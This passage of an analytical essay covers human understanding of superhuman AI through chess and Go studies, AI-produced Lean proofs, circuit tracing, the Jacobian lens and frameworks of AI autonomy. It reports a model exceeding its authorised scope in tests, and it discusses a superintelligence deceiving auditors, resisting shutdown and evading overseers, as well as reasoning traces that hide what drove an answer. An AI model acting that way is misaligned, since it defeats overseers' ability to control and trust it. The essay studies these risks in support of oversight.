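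Three of the grandmasters had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was rated just below 2700. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and the combined number of correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52.

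The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so part of the gain could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second round. But the scoring was strict. In the second round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which earned them no credit.

The players' comments are arguably better evidence than their scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a square that AlphaZero planned to reach in two moves, first placing the bishop where Black could chase it away with a pawn. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained that the detour provokes a pawn move that gives White something to attack later. This player found none of AlphaZero's moves for that concept in the first round and two out of four in the second. Another concept involved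 playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but rejected it in a later one, and the researchers concluded that the player had not learned the idea. They suspect that human players rely on rules of thumb that AlphaZero never acquired, such as getting the king to safety early.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp. This is reasonable for the concepts they taught, and it somewhat supports Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that can be explained. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of whether they could be taught, so the results cannot show how many of AlphaZero's ideas nobody could learn. The players became able to explain some of the program's decisions and predict a few more, but they learned nothing about how the network computes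 its moves.

### Better Go moves

Evidence from Go covers far more people but shows less about what they understood. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred moves. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

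Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. The timing is consistent with this, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in how professionals train. The scoring method also matters, because a player who memorises the moves a program usually chooses will score well when a similar program does the grading, whether or not the player can say why the moves are good.

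So people have come closer to playing as well as strong Go programs, and probably to anticipating their moves, but this did not help them find the programs' weaknesses. Professionals had been studying with KataGo for years without noticing the ring attack that later beat it, and an overseer would have cared more about that weakness than about KataGo's best moves.

### What a proof checker certifies

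In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. Quartz reported that the company published a 249-page manuscript and proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a mathematical argument. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published by OpenAI, says that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and take responsibility for their correctness, but that the arguments came from the AI.

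To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a person first defines an even number as twice some whole number and states the theorem using that definition. Then they give the steps: if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or results it has already checked. An author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and Lean will provisionally treat that step as proved. Quartz noted that OpenAI's files contained no such gaps.

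Suppose the author had mistakenly defined an even number as a multiple of one. Every whole number would then be even, and Lean would certify a theorem that was true but useless. So people still have to check the statement and its definitions. This takes expertise for a problem about prime numbers or fluids, which may depend on hundreds of earlier definitions, but it is far less work than checking the whole proof. A successful check also does not show which step contains the main idea.

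### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-documented case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model the flow of liquids and gases. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

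According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system proved that the speed of a fluid that starts at rest can grow without limit under a smooth force. A group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

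Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Lean code compiled and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct. But he said the 166-page paper did not distinguish important parts from routine ones, and that it might advance the field after "some serious re-writing". James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been working on a closely related problem and was in a dispute with OpenAI, but he was nearly as critical of the paper he had rushed out himself.

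People have an outline of the argument. OpenAI describes a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. The terms in the equations that describe this motion become enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. Knowing this is a bit like knowing the plan of the four-colour proof. To use the idea elsewhere, mathematicians would need to know how the proof achieves the cancellation and which features of the vortex are essential. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. Knowing only that the speed can become infinite does not provide these tools.

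A further problem emerged in October. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. The Lean check could not have caught this mismatch. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, so the result is probably correct. But anyone who studied the paper in September to understand the verified proof was reading a different argument, which Lean had not verified.

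### Claims still under review

Outsiders cannot yet examine the argument for another of the Millennium problems. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem by showing that the theory underlying much of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. The Hindustan Times reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it, and that they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

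Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the count of prime numbers strays from a standard estimate. The proof consists of Lean code with a four-page note. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, but Claude supplied key steps. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, he wrote that he was not yet an expert in those parts and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Maynard was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

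On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid's speed can become infinite without any outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. The Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the Riemann proof, but nobody outside the team had checked the Navier–Stokes claim. Three days later the newspaper added that no outsider had yet reported confirming that either proof's formal statement matches the original problem. The Navier–Stokes proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not released.

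The proof of the four-colour theorem had already shown that people can verify a proof without grasping it as a whole. With the Riemann proof, they can be nearly certain of a result that its own author cannot fully explain. The gap between people and machines is widening in this respect, because AI systems are producing proofs faster than mathematicians can understand them. But some of the difficulty clearly comes from bad writing and haste. Nobody has found a step or an idea in these proofs that people cannot understand after enough study, and a better exposition, perhaps written with the help of an AI, could provide much of the missing understanding.

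### Tracing a model's computation

Mathematicians can have a model's proof checked even if they cannot follow it, but nobody has a comparable way to check how the model itself works. Interpretability researchers therefore have to reconstruct its procedure from its internal activity. Single neurons are a poor starting point because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

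Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic developed to get around this. It has five steps:

1. **Build a substitute.** The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's main processing units, known as multilayer perceptrons. The training penalises both inaccuracy and having many parts active at once. The resulting parts, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
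2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The substitute makes mistakes, so the researchers add back the difference between its activity and the original's. They also hold fixed the model's attention, which determines what information it moves from earlier parts of the text.
3. **Draw a graph.** Each arrow connects one feature to another and shows how much the first contributes to the second. If a feature has activity *a* and its connection to another feature has weight *w*, the contribution is *a* × *w*. The input to each feature is the sum of the arrows that reach it.
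4. **Simplify.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes about nine-tenths of the features while losing about a fifth of the explanation. The researchers then label what is left and group similar features by hand.
5. **Test the result.** They change a feature's activity in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

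In one example the researchers gave the model an invented name and the start of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the correct position, and these combine to promote "DAG". This explains a particular decision by the mechanism that produced it, which neither the chess nor the Go study did.

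The substitute models capture only part of how the originals work. On prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions, the best substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next piece of text as the original only half the time. The correction in the second step makes the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. Before simplification, features accounted for about 80% of the important inputs in an average graph, and for 61% on a stricter measure that rewards complete explanations. The influence between features in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effects of switching features off in the original model, but errors grew as the researchers followed a change through more layers.

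Some failures occur at the step a reader would want to understand. When the researchers asked the model which of three dates was the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose answer B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the answer, which depended on attention. When they gave it a scrambled request for malicious software, the relevant part of the graph was almost entirely unexplained error, so they could not trace why the model refused. The substitute is likely to reproduce the model's behavior badly on unusual requests, which would especially interest an overseer.

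Researchers have been working on these gaps. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to include attention in the graphs. Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website, reports replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. So people can now explain more of what happens inside a given model than they could a few years ago. It is much less clear whether they are catching up, because the models are also changing. Researchers demonstrated circuit tracing on a small test model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while OpenAI describes the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

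### Words a model has not written

A more recent method reads a model's internal activity as a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A language model transforms a list of numbers, *h*, through a series of layers, and a fixed conversion turns the last layer's numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Applied directly to earlier layers, this conversion often gives nonsense, because those layers represent information differently. The lens therefore estimates how activity at an earlier layer ℓ affects the final layer:

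*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ

The derivative measures how much a slight change to the numbers at layer ℓ changes the final numbers, at the current position or later in the text. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts to get *J*ℓ. Multiplying the activity at layer ℓ by *J*ℓ and applying the usual conversion gives a ranked list of words that this activity generally makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging matters because it separates a general tendency to mention a concept from how the model uses the concept in one particular text.

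When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in its answer. Suppressing the activity that the lens can read made the model worse at complex internal reasoning, though it could still write fluently. This is the strongest reason to think the words are more than a by-product, since the model seems to need the activity behind them.

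Gurnee and colleagues compare this activity to the *global workspace* in a theory of the human mind, in which the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning by broadcasting it to many specialised processes. They do not claim that the model has experiences or the full architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, who revised the report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

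The lens could help an overseer explain a model's decision and sometimes give warning of one. In a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". Such words suggest that something needs investigating, but they do not explain how the model combined the concepts or what it will do next. The lens is also approximate, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form can show only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. This last limit could matter more for a superintelligence. AlphaZero's new chess ideas had no established names, and if a system had many ideas of that kind, the lens might show only loosely related words.

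Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it without special tools. This text should be informative because a model produces each piece of text in a fixed number of layers, so to carry out a long calculation it usually has to write down intermediate results and build on them. But the text can leave out things that influenced the answer, as the results from the Jacobian lens suggest. Developers could also make it less informative, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks good to readers or by building models that do more of their work without words.

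Even if the written reasoning accurately reflects how an AI reached its answer, there can be too much of it for people to read. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion pieces of text while working on Navier–Stokes. Someone who read 300 of them a minute without stopping would need more than 800 years to finish, so overseers would have to leave most of the reading to other software and find some reason to trust it.

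## What it means for an AI system to be self-directing

People posed the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI's agents worked on, but nobody could have directed every step of the agents' work. Whether such agents are autonomous depends on what the word means, and writers on AI use it for at least three different properties.

### Three properties that share a name

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of autonomy. *Self-sufficiency* is a system's ability to carry out its tasks without help. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for a person who can live independently. *Self-directedness* is a system's freedom from outside control over what it does. A region of a country can be autonomous in this sense.

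Philosophers often mean something more demanding called *self-legislation*, the capacity to decide one's own final goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A taxi driver who picks the route is choosing instrumental goals, because the passenger has already chosen the destination.

Researchers who use only the first two terms disagree about where goal-setting belongs. Bradshaw and colleagues discuss a proposal that autonomy means generating one's own goals, and treat it as a version of self-sufficiency. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, borrow both terms but count goal-setting as part of self-directedness. It seems clearer to keep it separate, since each property can occur without the other two:

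- **Self-sufficiency alone.** NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers directed them closely.
- **Self-directedness alone.** A robot vacuum cleaner may run all day with nobody supervising it, and get stuck under the sofa every morning.
- **Self-legislation alone.** A bedridden prisoner may have decided to devote her life to a political cause, although she needs help to eat and guards control what she does.

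### Matching freedom to ability

Bradshaw and colleagues plot self-directedness against self-sufficiency and name the problem that designers face in each corner:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A machine with few abilities and little freedom to act is a burden because people have to run it. The rovers were a case of under-reliance, since NASA's caution kept them from using abilities they had. Over-trust, the opposite mistake, means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. The article recommends increasing a machine's abilities and freedom together.

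A machine's position in the diagram also depends on its surroundings. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a thermostat is quite self-sufficient and self-directed at its one small task. But a home thermostat is not built to work outdoors in Antarctica. If left alone there, it would be just as self-directed but much less self-sufficient, a case of over-trust.

People can rely on the same machine too much for one task and too little for another. *Autonomy*, by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, describes a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car was driving itself with a safety driver on board. Its software detected a pedestrian pushing a bicycle six seconds before the impact, and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About a second before the impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But the engineers had given it no means of emergency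 braking, because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. Uber relied too heavily on the software to recognise what was on the road, but did not trust it enough to let it brake in an emergency, although a second of braking might not have saved her.

In the top right corner, which matters most for superintelligence, a machine's freedom matches its abilities, but the people working with it may still be unable to tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Bradshaw and colleagues want such a machine to signal its state and intentions, as a good teammate would. That is harder if its reasoning is as difficult to follow as the Navier–Stokes proof.

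The diagram treats self-directedness as something people grant, and the article insists that only people decide how much authority to delegate to machines. That was reasonable for rovers. The worry about a superintelligence is that it might gain freedom nobody had granted, by evading its overseers or persuading them. The diagram could then put it in the same corner as a system that had been given that freedom, without distinguishing the two.

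### Where a system's behaviour comes from

Wheeler understands autonomy in terms of control, so a self-governing machine is one that controls its own activity. It doesn't have to control everything that affects it. A footballer can't control the wind but can allow for it and still score from a free kick.

Wheeler builds on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who asked three questions about the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour. The first is how far the agent's own experience has shaped them. Two identical machines that learn from different histories may respond differently to the same situation, which gives each a kind of individuality. The second is how far the mechanisms emerge within the agent, as a flock emerges from birds that each follow simple local rules, rather than being imposed by an outside designer. The third is how far the agent can examine and change them, like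 a person who realises that they interrupt people and trains themselves to stop. Each answer is a matter of degree, so together they give an agent a position in what Wheeler calls "autonomy space".

A current language model has no obvious place in this space. Training shaped it thoroughly, but its developers chose the training, and every copy starts with the same weights. An agent built on the model can keep notes during a long task and revise its plans based on what it finds, but it does not usually change those weights. An agent with a long record of its own work therefore scores higher on experience and reflection than a fresh copy of the same model.

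Boden's three questions are about where behaviour comes from. A system could score highly on all three and still be unable to act without its overseer's permission, so her account does not measure self-directedness as Bradshaw and colleagues define it.

Wheeler thinks an individual learning history falls short of what a threatening superintelligence would need. In the scenario he examines, a machine generates its own goals, which diverge from ours, and harms us by acting on them. An individual learning history hints at such goals but does not supply them. He thinks full autonomy also requires a life-plan that the agent has formed for itself and can revise as it learns more.

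This raises hard questions, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether having one requires consciousness. Wheeler replaces them with one that seems more tractable. Philosophers use the term *pro-attitudes* for the desires, values and beliefs that govern how someone approaches the world. Could an AI system add new ones in response to evidence? He cites a proposal that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which AI researchers have used for a long time. The rule for updating a hypothesis *h* on evidence *e* is

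P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*).

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a café is good, and that good cafés are full 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. If you find the café full, Bayes' rule raises your confidence that it is good to 80%. The rule applies because the claim that the café is good is either true or false. A desire for coffee is neither, so the rule could revise it only if something counted as evidence for it. Whether anything could is part of the larger question of whether a system can choose its own goals.

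Wheeler's scenario may require the machine to have a life-plan, because he stipulates that its goals are its own. But his intuition that the threats arise only with a fully autonomous agent is doubtful. A superintelligence that never departed from a goal its builders gave it, such as raising a company's share price, would have no life-plan of its own, but it might still deceive auditors and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. It could even be more dangerous because it couldn't reconsider its goal. Wheeler speculates that a machine able to revise its plans and reflect on how its actions affect sentient beings might do less harm unknowingly, provided it had empathy for humankind.

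### How much autonomy people see

Some researchers doubt that machines have much autonomy in any demanding sense. In her 2026 conference talk *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calls robots that proactively determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". She compares machine autonomy to the autonomy of nations, none of which fully controls what happens within its borders, because neighbours affect its costs and its access to resources. On this view autonomy is a matter of degree, and a machine that depends on a company for electricity, chips and repairs is far from fully autonomous.

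Bryson also mentions a pilot study with a humanoid robot. When the researchers made the robot's workings more transparent, people understood it better and saw it as less autonomous and more under human control. Pilot results are weak evidence, but if this one holds up, part of the autonomy people see in machines comes from not knowing how the machines work.

Carro and Lagnado tested how people judge an AI system that chooses more or less for itself. Their British and American participants read about a user and an AI system whose actions ended with the system hacking bank accounts. In one version the user set the goal of making money and specified the hacking. In another the user only asked for money and the system decided to hack. In the last, the system itself decided to seek influence, concluded that money would help, and hacked the accounts to get it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how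 far each party caused the losses:

| Who chose what | AI system | User |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Participants rated the system as more of a cause of the losses when it chose the means, but their ratings did not rise significantly further when it also chose the goal. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the groups had just over 50 people each and their reported sizes add up to 162, although the researchers recruited 159. Because participants were judging causation, they may also have recognised the difference in autonomy without thinking that it affected who caused the losses. Still, the result suggests that public reaction to an incident will be a poor guide to whether an AI system chose its own goal or only the means to someone else's.

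### Scales of autonomy

Developers and regulators often want to know how autonomous a system is, and several groups have proposed levels of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability. Their example keeps the model, tools and computer the same and varies only the user's role. In each case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

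| User's role | What happens to the request | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the work and finds the sources. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes code. | Controls the whole workflow |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent reads reports while the user analyses the data. | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
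| Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks which literature it should explore further. | Can comment, pause the work and ask for changes |
| Approver | The agent chooses the sources and data. It asks for log-in details and for confirmation of the report's format. | Can approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures. | Can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

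The example shows that capability and freedom are separate, since the same agent could work at any of the five levels. Even the highest level is limited, and none of the levels amounts to self-legislation. When the user is an observer, the agent makes every decision about how to do the research, but the user chose the topic and can still switch the agent off.

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. In their suggested test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without any help. If it reaches a required success rate, it counts as an observer-level agent. Otherwise the user gradually becomes more involved, starting with approvals, until the agent succeeds. But this test mostly measures self-sufficiency. If developers made an agent request approval before every action, it would stall in the first round even if it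 needed no help, while an equally able agent without that restriction would pass. An agent that needed help but never asked for it would look less autonomous in the test than it would be in use.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Its scale ranges from a system that can act only as its principal (whoever directs it) dictates to one that is "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". This wording conflates the ability to act without oversight with the freedom to do so. A very capable system under constant supervision might be able to work without oversight but not be allowed to.

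Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish autonomy from three other properties: how much an agent can affect its environment, how general it is, and how complex its goals are. An agent at the top of the goal complexity scale can generate its own goal structures without limit. This is the closest any of these scales comes to describing self-legislation, but the description is ambiguous. An agent that invented thousands of subgoals for an assigned task might fit it without ever having decided what to pursue for its own sake.

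Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, go further and use two scales. The researchers, who work for the oil company ExxonMobil, compare AI agents to employees who could do a task alone but still need a manager's approval. One scale, C1 to C5, rates what a system can do. The other, A1 to A5, rates what the company allows it to do, from running a single task when a person calls it to making decisions under a general policy. Capability sets an upper limit on permission, and the company then considers how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it.

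Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. A group of agents that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data has capability C4, because it can break a broad goal into steps, but the company runs it at A3, under supervision, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A system that helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year has capability C3 but runs at A2, where it can only advise, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, the company has accepted some under-reliance to avoid over-trust. Zheng and colleagues say these deployments demonstrate that the framework is effective, but they report no comparison with other ways of managing the systems, so the cases show only that people can apply it.

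### The case against levels, and what remains of it

Bradshaw and colleagues think the whole idea of levels of autonomy is a mistake, and cite a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board that urged the Pentagon to stop debating levels. Several of their seven reasons concern usefulness. For example, levels offer designers little guidance and do not cover teamwork between people and machines. The most serious objections are that a machine performs many functions at once, each with its own division of labour, and that levels do not form a consistent order.

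The two ExxonMobil scales show why it can be hard to rank systems by autonomy. Zheng and colleagues say that the data-repair system could also run at A2. That version, (C4, A2), would be more capable than a system at (C3, A3) but have less freedom, so which is more autonomous depends on how much weight each scale gets. Any single scale that combines ability and freedom implicitly assigns those weights.

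This is a good argument against one combined scale, but it largely doesn't apply to separate scales for separate properties. Levels also have a practical advantage that the Defense Science Board's designers may not have needed. The people who approve AI systems at a large company include lawyers and risk managers, and a short list of permissions gives them something definite to allow or refuse. The objection about simultaneous functions still holds. The Uber car's software had too much freedom in one function and too little in another, and a single rating for the whole car would not have shown this, so permissions have to be set for each function separately.

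Whether any existing system reaches the top level of autonomy also depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey from September 2026, sorts the existing scales by whether they focus on the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role, and states that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if "fully autonomous" means able to do every task without oversight, but even a simple background program might qualify if it means carrying out one assigned task without anyone's involvement.

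### What the measures of 2026 cover

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is about self-sufficiency. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes the current version of the measure. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A model that fails half the time is hardly self-sufficient in the ordinary sense, and its time horizon would be shorter if it had to succeed more often. METR chooses the tasks, and the result would be the same whether a company let the model work freely or checked everything it did.

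Two announcements from September 2026 come closer to describing self-direction, though neither shows a system deciding what research is for. Anthropic and OpenAI both claim that their systems are becoming more self-sufficient, with limited freedom over how to do the work. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting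 four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a problem of self-directedness, because the model acted with freedom that nobody had granted it. Making the model more capable would not by itself solve the problem, and could make each overstep more serious.

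An AI system that exceeds the scope of its task doesn't necessarily have goals of its own. It may have pursued its assigned goal too single-mindedly or misunderstood the limits. Similarly, a plumber asked to fix a leak might knock through a wall without permission because that is the quickest way to the pipe, even if the leak is all they care about. Overseers would still need to stop the system, but they would look for different causes than if it had adopted a new final goal.

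### Proposals for superintelligence that does not direct itself

If a system can have some of these properties without the others, people might be able to build a superintelligence without making it self-directing. K. Eric Drexler offers the most detailed version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thinks researchers have been too quick to imagine advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals and improves itself, and he proposes *comprehensive AI services* instead.

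His argument starts from AI research, which consists of tasks that people now do. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, one after another. AI systems would then help produce better AI systems at an increasing pace, but the improvement would be spread across many tools and research projects, and no single system would need to rewrite itself. The services would include developing new services, so people could get whatever they would want from a general agent. Together, these services would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, without being an agent.

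Drexler gives the example of a superhuman translator, which might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry but would take in a text, return a text and stop. It would not need a plan for the future of the world. If its developers reward only quality and efficiency, he argues, they will tend to focus all its computation on translating. His argument is convincing for translation, which has a clear end, but less so for running a company or a military campaign, where each decision changes what comes next.

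For such cases, Drexler proposes that AI systems advise and people decide. He expects pressure in markets and on battlefields to make people hand over *tactical* decisions, where reaction time matters. He thinks the pressure is weak for *strategic* decisions, because more is at stake, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. His argument depends heavily on that last assumption. If the advice were as hard to follow as the proofs of 2026, with no proof checker to verify it, people might formally make the decisions but in practice accept whatever the system recommended.

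Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a different design in 2025, which they call *Scientist AI*. It is meant to understand the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. People could use it for research, or as part of a safeguard that blocks an agent's proposed action if Scientist AI estimates that the probability of serious harm is too high. Drexler allows for agents with bounded tasks, but Scientist AI itself is meant to have no goals in the world.

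Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described a less specific idea in 2025, which he called *humanist superintelligence*. He wants very advanced systems that always serve people, work on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and have limited autonomy. He describes what the company intends to build but does not explain how the limits would hold, so his proposal is closer to a permission level than to a design.

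The main objection to all three proposals is that agents are useful and competition pushes people to adopt them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking an hour's work would take more than eight hours, so a company that required approval for every action would fall far behind one that did not. Feng and colleagues also worry that users who approve many actions will stop paying attention and approve some they should refuse. Companies can limit approval to consequential actions, but then they need a way to recognise which actions those are.

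A system without goals can also become part of an agent. Someone could write a short program that queries it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carries out that action, returns the result and repeats the process. The combination would pursue the goal, even though the question-answering system itself would be unchanged. The system's designers could refuse to build such a program, but they would also have to prevent everyone else with access from building one.

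Drexler accepts much of this. He expects people to want some systems that plan and act, and he concedes that advanced AI services would make it possible to build superintelligent agents. He replies that the services would come first, so the world could already have superintelligent advice and security systems to contain such an agent by the time anyone built one. His argument depends on events happening in that order and on people using the time to prepare. By 2025, when Feng and colleagues were writing, companies were already selling agents that could browse the web and operate a computer, although users still set the agents' tasks.

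## Whether an AI system could choose its own final goals

Unlike today's agents, a self-legislating system would choose its own final goals. According to a well-known argument, no rational agent would do this, because it would have no reason to replace the final goal it already had. The argument starts from the idea that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

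The *orthogonality thesis*, named in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use for any purpose. One of his examples is an AI system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

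Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not store very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that engineers could easily produce whichever one they wanted. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. These are different claims, since an outcome can be possible but very unlikely, such as a fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row.

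Some philosophers think that certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom doesn't dispute that this is irrational, but he replies that the man could still be superb at planning, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system would do.

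Agents with very different final goals may still want many of the same things as means to those goals. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. Whether an agent wants to count sand or cure diseases, it will usually do better if it continues to exist, has more resources and becomes more intelligent. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described such tendencies in two papers from 2008 and called them "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge, and few people feel an urge to file a tax return even though most have good instrumental reasons to do it.

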